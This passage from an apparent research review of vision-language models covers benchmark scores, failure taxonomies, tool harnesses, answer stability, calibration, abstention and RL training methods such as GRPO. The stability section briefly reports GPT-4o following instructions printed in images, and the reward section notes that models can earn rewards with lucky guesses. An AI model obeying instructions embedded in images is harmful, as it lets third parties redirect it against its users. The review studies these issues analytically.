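| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 55.2% | 45.8% | 36.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 43.3% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.0% | 38.1% | 35.2% | 21.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra without the picture or video | 6.6% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

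GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the 25 models in the paper. Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 55.4% (± 4.2 points) on Scale Labs's leaderboard, which effectively ties it with GPT-6 Astra. Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in the family that does so well on BabyVision, scored only a third on this benchmark. Social questions were the hardest for 21 of the 25 models, and nearly all the models did worse on video than on still images.

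People scored so high partly because the reviewers removed questions on which people disagreed. Guo and colleagues also say that the results on people's intentions and beliefs measure agreement with the annotators rather than the truth about the people in the pictures. But a gap of about 40 points is too large for this to explain. The human participants were right 85.7% of the time even on the 63 questions where they said they were unsure.

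The marking is sometimes harsh. One question is why a woman in a workshop takes objects from the other workers. GPT-6 Astra, using tools, answered that she was an inspector or supervisor checking whether the pieces were made correctly. The answer failed because it didn't mention that she gives them back. When judges from OpenAI and Google re-marked the answers of five models, they agreed with Claude Opus 5 on over 95% of them, so the scores don't depend much on the judge. But all three judges used the same lists of required points, and none was given the pictures.

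GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the picture or video. That is a mirage score of 12% by Asadi and colleagues' formula, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro. GPT-6 Astra answered only four questions correctly on all three blind attempts, and most of its other successes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether one boat passed in front of or behind another. The blind prompt told the model not to guess, which probably lowered the score somewhat. The result is still much better than most visual benchmarks achieve, and it means models can't do well on HSS through language priors alone.

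### Sorting 8,573 failures

To find out why models failed, Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assign a main cause to each of the 8,573 wrong first attempts by 24 of the models.

| Cause | Family | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | Perception | 19.9% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | Perception | 12.2% |
| Misread which way something faces | Perception | 12.0% |
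| Took an overlap in the picture for an alignment in space | Perception | 9.1% |
| Missed the decisive cue | Latent inference | 21.3% |
| Misread motion or the order of events | Latent inference | 7.9% |
| Misread a hidden quantity from its visible traces | Latent inference | 7.4% |
| Misread intent, feeling or relationship | Latent inference | 4.4% |
| Misjudged a line of sight | Reasoning | 2.6% |
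| Converted to the wrong viewpoint | Reasoning | 1.4% |
| Got the consequence or the question's condition wrong | Reasoning | 1.3% |
| Gave no definite answer | – | 0.6% |

Perception accounted for 53% of the failures, latent inference for 41% and reasoning for 5%. On still images, perception's share was 66%. On video, latent inference was the largest category at 57%, mainly because models more often missed the decisive cue.

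These percentages depend heavily on where Guo and colleagues drew the boundaries, and moving those boundaries changes the percentages without relabeling any answers. A decisive cue is often plainly visible, as in a rugby video where the winners raise their arms after the final whistle. If missing such a cue counts as a failure of perception, perception's share rises to about 74%. But a flat picture doesn't directly show distances, so errors about fit and alignment could count as latent inference, which would lower perception's share to about 32%.

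The share of failures attributed to reasoning stays small after both changes, but it depends on what the labeller could see. The labeller, Claude Opus 5, received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the picture or the model's chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 40 tokens, after nearly 2,900 tokens of thinking.

In one example, the picture shows a robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air, and the question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program, but the right answer is that somebody has to turn it over. The model may not have noticed that the robot was upside down, or it may have noticed and not realised that this mattered. A labeller can't tell which from the answer but still has to choose a cause.

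The share of errors that come from reasoning also depends on the kind of question. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge, which are many of the questions where reasoning is most likely to fail. Reasoning errors would probably make up a much larger share on multi-step problems such as Dai and colleagues' card puzzles.

Guo and colleagues also report that different models tend to fail for the same reason. When at least five models failed a question, a median of 80% of them received the same label. The pattern may be real, but the labeller was given the same question and reference answer each time, which would make it more likely to choose the same label regardless of what the models had done.

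### A second look at the picture

Claude Code and Codex are harnesses that let a model run programs, so it can enlarge part of a picture, pull extra frames from a video or measure positions. If a model fails because it overlooked something, a closer look should help. Guo and colleagues tested this on 388 of the questions.

| Harness and model | Model alone | With harness | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
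| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% | 72 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% | 57 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 35.8% | 18 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 54.4% | 59.3% | 14 |

All four models improved, and their combined failures fell from 944 to 759. In the rugby video, Claude Opus 5 on its own named the wrong winner because it mistook a kneeling player for a beaten one. With Claude Code, it extracted more frames from the seconds after the whistle, zoomed in on a small group of players and got the right answer.

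The gains can't all be attributed to better perception, because the models running in Claude Code also wrote 12 to 14 times as much thinking text as they did alone. With Codex, the amount of thinking text at most about doubled, and accuracy also improved much less. Giving a model the same amount of extra thinking without the tools would help separate the two effects.

Depth errors hardly changed. The models mistook an overlap for an alignment 102 times without a harness and 101 times with one. The harnesses fixed about a quarter of the original cases, but nearly as many new ones appeared. Errors in every other category of perception and latent inference fell by 19% to 37%. Errors in the three reasoning categories rose from 47 to 56, a change too small to mean much.

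One of the new depth errors shows how this can happen. The question was where a light bulb hanging above a bald man would land if it fell. On its own, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind him" on all three attempts. With Claude Code, it measured the bulb's position to a fraction of a pixel, drew a vertical line down the picture and found that the line crossed the man's head. It considered that the bulb might hang some way behind him, but dismissed this and answered that the bulb would hit his head.

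Guo and colleagues correctly conclude that enlarging a flat image can't recover lost depth, but the picture still contained clues to the depth. According to the reference answer, the bulb must be behind the man because it lights the top of his head and casts no shadow under his chin. People use such clues, and the model presumably did too before the harness gave it tools, which measured the wrong thing very precisely.

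### More thinking about the same picture

Most companies let users choose how much a model thinks before it answers. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at every available setting without a harness, so any gain had to come from more thinking about the same input.

From the lowest to the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose by 8.2 points on questions about time and cause, 12.5 on space and objects, 15.5 on social questions and 7.8 on abstract ones. The average gain, weighted by the number of questions in each category, was about 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, about 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

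The improvement wasn't steady. The highest effort setting gave the best score in only five of twelve cases (three models in four areas). GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on questions about earlier events fell from 64% to 50% when its effort was raised one level above "high". But there are only 50 such questions, and each model answered them once at each setting, so the drop amounts to seven questions and could easily be chance.

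Guo and colleagues infer that deliberate thinking isn't the main source of success on HSS, much as people often make these judgements before thinking about them. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash fit this view, but it seems too strong for GPT-6 Astra, since 11 points is more than a quarter of the remaining gap between that model and people.

### Whether better reasoning could help

Results like these invite a simple argument: the errors are perceptual, so better reasoning can't fix them. For the conclusion to follow, all of these claims would have to be true:

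1. Most of the errors come from misreading the picture.
2. When a model misreads a picture, the correct information never reached the part of the model that reasons.
3. Reasoning can't supply information that was missing at the start.

The labels on HSS failures only weakly support the first claim, because the share of perceptual errors could be as low as a third or as high as three quarters, depending on the definitions. That share also varies between tests. On the chart questions described earlier, many errors were composition failures, in which models could read the values when asked but failed to combine them correctly.

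The second claim is true of some errors. More reasoning won't let a model read a label that has shrunk to a blur inside one visual token, or describe an event that happened between two video frames. When Guo and colleagues cut the maximum number of frames from 500 to 10, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on the video questions fell from 51.7% to 33.8%.

Many other misreadings happen even though the information is available. For example, Vo and colleagues trained a classifier just to count an altered animal's legs from a vision encoder's output. It was usually right, while the VLMs almost never were. The fault here probably lies in how the language model uses the encoder's output. The evidence isn't conclusive, because information that a specially trained classifier can extract may still be hard for a language model to use. But it does show that a wrong description of an image doesn't prove that the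 encoder is weak.

The harness results count against the third claim. The tools let each model decide whether it needed a closer look, choose where to look and judge whether the new view settled the question, without changing its vision encoder or any other weights. Those decisions are reasoning, and they reduced most kinds of perceptual error. GPT-6 Astra also improved when it thought for longer without a new view of the picture, which suggests that it already had some of the information it needed but hadn't used it on a quicker attempt.

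The argument therefore fails as a general rule, although it may hold for particular weaknesses. The best candidate is a group of 27 HSS questions about what a person or object could reach, such as whether a white-haired bystander could touch a lamp post without moving. GPT-6 Astra got 22% of them right at both its lowest and highest effort settings. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored nine points lower on the whole test, got 59% at both. The group is small, but the difference suggests that the pictures contain enough information and that GPT-6 Astra lacks some ability to judge distance that longer thinking doesn't provide.

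## Stable answers, calibrated confidence and abstention

Most of the scores so far come from asking a model each question once, in one wording, about one version of a picture. They don't show whether the model would give the same answer to a reworded question, whether it would succeed again on a second attempt, or whether its stated confidence helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Small changes to the picture or the wording

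In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and it answered yes. It answered no when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, and also when they kept the picture the same but rephrased the question. The model's probability for "yes" changed by large amounts from one shift to the next, so the changes in its answer weren't just small movements around 50%.

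To find out how common this is, they used NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 simple questions about photographs. They made 27 altered versions of each picture:

- They shifted it sideways by up to 16 pixels, with whatever left one edge reappearing at the other.
- They added or cropped a border of up to 16 pixels.
- They shrank it to 90% of its size or rotated it by 30 degrees.
- They printed a short instruction across it in red, such as to answer "No".

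A language model also wrote ten paraphrases of each question and translated it into 11 languages. Rosenfeld and colleagues switched off random sampling, so any change in the answer had to come from the change in input.

They measure stability with the entropy of a model's answers:

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the share of versions that received answer a. H is zero if every version gets the same answer, and the question then counts as stable for that model.

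| Model | Altered pictures that changed the answer | Pictures with at least one changed answer | The same, sideways shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% | 11% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 14% | 93% | 19% |

The figures for the last two models come from only 560 pictures. GPT-4o's 93% is also misleading, because the printed instructions alone changed its answer on 92% of the pictures. Following instructions printed in a picture is a security problem, which is different from misreading a picture that has moved slightly. GPT-4o was about as stable as the small open models when pictures were shifted sideways.

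The changed answers cluster on certain pictures. If each of the 27 alterations had an independent 7% chance of changing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, 86% of the pictures would have at least one changed answer (1 − 0.93²⁷). Only 36% did, but their answers changed often. On another benchmark, shifts affected 31% of counting questions for this model but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

Shifts probably have this effect partly because the software cuts the picture into patches, and moving the picture by two pixels, which a person would hardly notice, changes the contents of nearly all of them.

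A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, since a model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly stable. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest model in the table, changed its answers least. It shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which may remove much of the effect of a small shift. Models are also sometimes right to change their answers, since rotating a photograph can change the correct answer to a question like "Is the squirrel climbing up?" But the models also changed answers that didn't depend on orientation.

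Stable answers are more likely to be right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of all questions correctly, and 91% of those on which its answer stayed the same under all changes of picture, wording and language. These made up 43% of the questions, so its accuracy on the rest was about 69%. A user could ask a question in several ways and trust the answer more if it stays the same, although about one in eleven of the fully stable answers was still wrong.

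Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used the stability of small open models' answers to each question to predict whether a larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, would answer it correctly. When 92% of the answers it selected were right, the classifier found 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence. Gemini was right about 82% of the time overall, so the selected answers were about ten points more accurate than its answers as a whole. The classifier was trained on other NaturalBench questions with known results, so it might do less well on unfamiliar kinds of question. All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may be more stable.

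### Equivalent questions about left and right

A paraphrase written by a language model may differ slightly in meaning from the original question. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by testing only left and right. Its benchmark, TableTest, has computer-generated pictures of objects side by side on a table, such as a blender to the right of a cupcake. Its 64 objects give 4,032 ordered pairs. Three small open models could each name the objects at least 96% of the time when the objects were shown alone.

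The researchers asked about each arrangement in eight ways. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Task | InstructBLIP 7B | Llama 3.2 11B | Idefics2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a statement is true or false | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| Pick a true statement from four | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Pick a false statement from four | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| Say whether A is to the left or right of B | 51% | 98% | 85% |
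| Name both objects in "The … is to the left of the …" | 36% | 26% | 39% |
| Complete "A is to the … of B" | 52% | 74% | 84% |

Llama 3.2 scored 98% on one task but 26% on a fill-in task that required the same fact about the picture. The answer format may explain part of the gap, since a reply that named only one object counted as wrong. But the model scored 96% on the fill-in task when it received a written description instead of the picture, so it could follow the instructions.

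All three models did worse than guessing when they had to pick a false statement. Two of the four statements were false, so a random choice would be right half the time. Llama 3.2 and Idefics2 scored about 85% on this task with written descriptions.

Word order also affected accuracy. When object A was on the left, the models averaged 89% if the question offered "to the left of" before "to the right of", and 66% if the order was reversed. InstructBLIP had apparently learned to write "left" almost regardless of the picture, as it completed the last kind of sentence correctly 92% of the time when the answer was "left" and 12% when it was "right".

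Khemlani and colleagues argue that consistency across such prompts may matter more than a high score on one of them, because users can work around predictable errors. The three models are obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, a single prompt is a poor measure of whether a model understands left and right, since testing Llama 3.2 only on the either/or question would have suggested that it did.

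### Success once and success every time

Even with an identical picture and question, repeated attempts can give different answers. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly in all *k*. For a question with probability *p* of a correct answer on each attempt, and with independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

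pass^k = pᵏ

A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 99% chance of at least one correct answer in five independent attempts (1 − 0.4⁵), but only an 8% chance of five correct answers (0.6⁵).

The two measures also distinguish models that have the same accuracy on a single attempt:

| Model | Single attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 60% chance on every question | 60% | 99% | 8% |
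| Always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Pass@5 is a sensible measure when somebody can easily check each answer, as with a computer program that can be run against tests. It's a poor measure for a blind person who photographs a medicine packet and asks for the dose, because they can't tell which of the five answers is correct. Pass^5 is a much better measure for that use.

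*ZeroBench* reports both. It has 100 hard questions about images. One asks for the number of dumbbells in a photograph plus the number of kettlebells plus the total weight of some of them. The benchmark includes only questions that the frontier models of the time couldn't answer, so all 20 models tested at its release in 2025 scored 0% on a single attempt. This score doesn't mean that the models failed at visual questions in general.

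Repeated attempts changed the results slightly. The ZeroBench website gives pass@5 scores for 19 of those models. Of these, 15 solved at least one question within five attempts, and the top score was 7%. None solved any question on all five attempts.

The benchmark also splits its questions into 334 smaller ones, each covering one step. The best model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got only 24.3% of these right. If a question needs three such steps and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is about 1% (0.243³). The models usually got the individual steps wrong, which is enough to explain most of the early failures without assuming a special weakness in combining facts.

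After a year and 26 newer models, the best scores had risen to 19% for pass@5 and 6% for pass^5. If one model achieved both, it solved 13 questions on some attempts but not others, about twice as many as it solved every time. Most failures still came from miscounting objects or misreading details.

Kimi (2026) published newer ZeroBench pass@5 scores in July, when it launched its Kimi K3 model. It followed the official settings and ran each model five times, both with and without Python as a tool.

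| Model | pass@5 without tools | pass@5 with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 34% |

Only the scores without tools can be compared with the earlier 19%, and the best of them is four questions higher. Kimi didn't report pass^5 scores, so these results show what the models can sometimes do but not how reliably they do it. A model with a pass@5 of 46% could have a pass^5 anywhere from 0% to 46%.

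### Confidence that matches accuracy

An unstable model would be less of a problem if it knew when it was likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in the bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It gives another 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 of them (50%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

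*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found much larger errors. It comes from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The test has 3,500 questions that ask for the name of something in a picture, such as a bird species or aircraft type, and it deliberately leaves out reasoning. For the calibration experiment, the researchers asked five models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

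| Model | ECE | Slope | Accuracy in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 0.550 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3% | 0.396 | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0% | 0.541 | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 64.8% | 0.261 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 69.0% | 0.252 | 23.5% |

The slope measures how much accuracy rises with confidence, and would ideally be 1. All five models were severely overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro reported at least 95% confidence in over 85% of its answers, although it got fewer than half of the questions right in the main test. Only GPT-5.1 made real use of low confidence scores.

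The ranking by ECE partly reflects accuracy. A model that always claimed 90% confidence would have an ECE of 43% if it were right 47% of the time and 65% if it were right 25% of the time, though its confidence scores would be equally uninformative in both cases. GPT-5.1's slightly lower ECE than Gemini 3 Pro's is therefore more impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.1 was right only about half as often.

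The test probably also exaggerates how overconfident models are in everyday use. Zhou and colleagues removed the questions that five frontier models had all answered correctly, along with some of the other easy ones. A model whose confidence was accurate for ordinary pictures would look overconfident on a set chosen for difficulty. The marking is also strict, since "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise. But these choices seem unlikely to explain errors of 40 points or more.

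*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested the confidence that VLMs stated in their answers to academic and mathematical questions. It found most of them overconfident, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task. Models trained to reason about images were better calibrated than the others, even on mathematics tests where accuracy was similar, so accuracy and calibration can improve separately.

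Researchers are also trying to train models to be better calibrated. *VL-Calibration* (2026) does this with small Qwen3-VL models and examines 1,000 answers by hand. Most of the confident errors came from perceiving things that weren't in the image or misperceiving things that were, and others came from flawed shortcuts in reasoning. The analysis counts any confidence above 40% as high, so some of these errors were made with only moderate confidence. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) combines calibration with a step where the model checks its own output, to reduce false claims about objects, their attributes and their relations.

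### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) brought this idea to VQA. It evaluates a model by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the error rate on those questions.

Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Its coverage would be 100% and its risk 30%. If it answers only the 40 questions on which it is most confident and gets 38 right, its coverage falls to 40% and its risk to 5%, but it leaves unanswered 32 questions that it would have got right.

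Whitehead and colleagues tested four VQA models, of which CLIP-ViL was the most accurate at 70.0%. When it answered or abstained based on the probability of its top answer, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions while keeping its risk to 1%. They then trained a small separate network, the Selector, to predict an answer's score from the picture, question and answer. This raised coverage at the same risk to 15.7%. Perfect scoring of the model's answers would have raised it to 65.7%.

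| Risk allowed | Coverage, top probability | Coverage, Selector | Correct answers lost with Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 78% |
| 5% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 49% |
| 10% | 54.0% | 55.8% | 28% |
| 20% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 5% |

The last column is calculated from the others. At 1% risk, for example, the Selector's correct answers amount to 0.99 × 15.7%, or about 15.5% of all questions, compared with 70% if the model had answered everything. Reducing the error rate from 30% to 20% meant withholding very few correct answers, but getting it down to 1% meant withholding more than three quarters of them.

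A more accurate model isn't always better at selective prediction, which depends on giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. ViLBERT, with an accuracy of 67.5%, covered 7.5% of the questions at 1% risk when its top probability was used as the confidence score, slightly more than the more accurate CLIP-ViL. Lowering every confidence score by the same rule can reduce the ECE without changing how the answers rank, which leaves the trade-off between coverage and risk the same. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to refuse.

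How cautious a model should be depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Whitehead and colleagues propose a score, Effective Reliability, that gives an answer its usual marks if it is at least partly right, deducts a penalty c if it is entirely wrong, and gives zero for abstaining. If answers are simply right or wrong and the chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

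The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds 50% if c is 1, 91% if c is 10, and 99% if c is 100. With c at 100, CLIP-ViL lost an average of 21.6 marks per question when it answered everything, but gained an average of 0.08 when it used the Selector.

A threshold like this only works if the confidence scores match how often the answers are right. If Gemini 3 Pro had answered WorldVQA questions only when its confidence was at least 95%, it would still have answered over 85% of them. Assuming the same accuracy as in the main test, at most about 56% of those answers could have been right, even if they included all its correct ones.

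The four models in the 2022 study are obsolete, and current VLMs can decline in words, though many rarely do. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 0.6% of the WorldVQA questions in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 declined 3.4%, and two large Qwen3-VL models declined none. GPT-5.1 declined the most, 16.3%. It was still wrong on about 71% of the questions it answered, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as answering only when certain. GPT-5.2 declined 5.4% and was right about as often when it answered (29.5%, compared with 29.3% for GPT-5.1), so declining more often did not clearly make GPT-5.1's answers more accurate.

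Newer models recognise more of the pictures. In Kimi's July results, Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7% and Kimi K3 scored 51.0% on a version of WorldVQA labelled "ForceAnswer". The label suggests that the models had to answer every question. If so, the scores can't show whether newer models are better at declining to answer.

### Questions with false premises

When a question assumes something false about an image, correcting the assumption can be more useful than abstaining. If somebody asks what colour the vase on a table is, and there is no vase, the model should say that the table has no vase on it, because "I don't know" leaves the mistake uncorrected.

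Whitehead and colleagues give an example of a question that made no sense for its picture. The Selector abstained, while the method based on the top probability gave a wrong answer. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, and neither method could have explained what was wrong with the question. Their test also wasn't designed to reward corrections. Under the VQA scoring rule, pointing out a false premise earns marks only if the human annotators wrote the same thing.

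It also matters whether the difficulty lies in the model or in the question. A better model might recognise a rare bird that an older one can't name, but no model can read a label that the photograph doesn't show. Whitehead and colleagues designed the Selector to estimate the model's uncertainty, but some of the questions it declined were ambiguous or unanswerable. They note that an earlier selection method for text questions had not generalised to unanswerable ones, so a method that works on one kind of question may not work on the other.

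A model should respond to the blurred chart labels and missing pictures described earlier as it should to a false premise, because the user needs to know what the model couldn't see.

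## Longer reasoning and the training behind it

Many current VLMs write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers often train them to do this with reinforcement learning. Written steps may help a model combine facts it has already read from the picture. They may also help it read the picture correctly, but that claim needs separate evidence.

There is fairly good evidence that reasoning before answering helps models combine facts. State Realization Tuning, which taught models to write down the relevant facts before answering, corrected most of their composition failures. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial questions about video, compares nine models with and without thinking. On questions that require combining several frames, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and eight of the nine models improved. On questions about the current view alone, it lowered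 accuracy by an average of 1.0 point.

### Training on a group of answers

A common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers, with random sampling so that they differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program turns each reward rᵢ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the group's average μ and dividing by the group's standard deviation σ:

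   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose a model answers the kitchen question from the start of this report four times:

| Answer | How the model got there | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Found the refrigerator and looked to its right | 1 | +1 |
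| Chair | Assumed that kitchens have chairs | 1 | +1 |
| Table | Assumed that kitchens have tables | 0 | −1 |
| Stool | Described the chair accurately, then called it a stool | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

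Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training here encourages the lucky guess as much as the careful answer, and it discourages the accurate description that ended in "stool". Over many questions, looking carefully should succeed more often than guessing, but only slightly more often if the training answers are easy to guess.

### Rewarding sub-questions

One remedy is to reward the intermediate steps too. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (June 2026), Amjith trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to ask and answer its own sub-questions. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and it included at least one answered sub-question, and −1 otherwise. The training included no examples of how to break a question down.

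The main test used 500 questions about photographs from A-OKVQA, whose questions often need outside knowledge. The original model scored 46.8%. Ordinary GRPO, which trained it to answer directly, raised this to 51.6%. Self-questioning, which added sub-questions, raised it to 52.2%, only 0.6 points more than ordinary GRPO, or three more correct answers.

Amjith also trained models on CLEVR's computer-generated shapes and tested them on A-OKVQA's photographs. The self-questioning model scored 49.4%, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 47.0%. Amjith concludes that breaking questions down is a skill that transfers to new kinds of picture. The evidence is weak, because the self-questioning model answered only 13 more questions correctly than the original model. The comparison also doesn't include the original model with the prompt that asks for sub-questions, so the prompt alone may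 have produced the gain.

Transfer in the other direction went badly. After self-questioning training on A-OKVQA, the model scored 81.0% on CLEVR when it wrote sub-questions and 97.6% when it answered directly. It could clearly still recognize the shapes, but the extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes on questions it could answer directly. Many of its sub-questions just repeated the original question. The reward requires a sub-question but doesn't measure whether the sub-question is useful or the model's answer to it is correct.

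### Rewarding the description

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model's description of the picture separately. The model first writes a description, then its reasoning and an answer. In a second pass, the same model receives only the question and its own description, without the picture. If it answers correctly, the description earns a reward. The program calculates separate advantages for the two passes, and in one comparison this made training take about a quarter longer than with ordinary GRPO. In ComPABench, asking for a description without rewarding its content had not helped.

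The researchers trained three small models on about 47,000 examples from 24 datasets. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, later tested the method on two newer models using the same training data. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, though some of the benchmarks differed between the two teams.

| Model | Before training | Reward for answer only | Reward for description too | Tested by |
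|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 | Li, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 | Li, Yu and colleagues |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 | Li, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.0 | 46.5 | 47.9 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.6 | 57.0 | 58.2 | Yang and colleagues |

The description reward improved all five models' scores by 1.2 to 3.5 points. The much larger gains over the untrained Qwen2.5-VL models are harder to interpret. For example, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 27.1% on a benchmark of yes/no questions before training, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It probably lost marks for something other than poor vision, such as the format of its answers.

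The same problem affects the results on spatial tests, which Li, Yu and colleagues present as evidence that the method generalizes. On OmniSpatial, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 27.3% to 44.2% after training. But *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.2% on the same test for the same model without extra training. The two teams used different prompts, and much of the apparent gain may come from a low starting score.

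The description reward also checks only whether a description is sufficient to answer the question, not whether it is true. A model that correctly guesses "chair" can write "there is a chair to the right of the refrigerator", answer from that sentence and receive both rewards. Li, Yu and colleagues tried to measure such shortcuts by counting correct answers that came with inadequate descriptions. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate of such answers averaged 8.7% across the seven benchmarks, both with and without the description reward.

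### What the training improves

Yang and colleagues tried to find out whether this kind of training mainly improves vision or reasoning. They took the questions that a model got wrong and estimated how many of the errors each kind of help could fix:

- **Better vision:** a stronger model described the picture without seeing the question, and the original model tried again with that description.
- **Better reasoning:** the original model described the picture, and the stronger model answered from that description.

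Across benchmarks, GRPO helped less where better descriptions would have fixed more errors, and more where better reasoning accounted for a larger share of the fixable errors. These estimates are rough because each error had four chances to be fixed by better descriptions but only two by better reasoning, so lucky guesses inflate the figure for descriptions more.

Scores on PerceptionBench, a test of basic visual skills, show a similar pattern. Training with a reward for the answer alone changed Qwen3-VL-2B's score from 22.7% to 21.3% and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 24.8% to 25.7%. With the description reward, the two models scored 23.7% and 29.1%, respectively.

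Yang and colleagues also tried to train the models' attention directly. Their method, GRAD, finds the best answer in each group and trains the model to attend to the same parts of the picture for the worse answers as it did for the best one. This raised the seven-benchmark averages to 49.4% and 59.5%, slightly above the results with the description reward. Replacing the best answer with a random one from the group removed the benefit.

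### Whether long chains drift from the picture

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight did worse on five tests of perception. Models trained only with reinforcement learning usually declined less than those first given supervised fine-tuning on worked examples.

The researchers found that the reasoning models attended less to the visual tokens and more to the instructions, especially as the chain of reasoning grew longer. When they artificially varied the length of the chains, accuracy generally rose and then fell as the chains grew, and the best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Removing the content of the reasoning altogether also lowered accuracy.

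To summarise this trade-off, they plot accuracy on perception questions against accuracy on reasoning questions at different reasoning lengths, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and measure the area under the curve. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model. ThinkLite-VL-7B scored lower than OpenVLThinker-7B (0.52 against 0.54) but was more accurate on both kinds of question.

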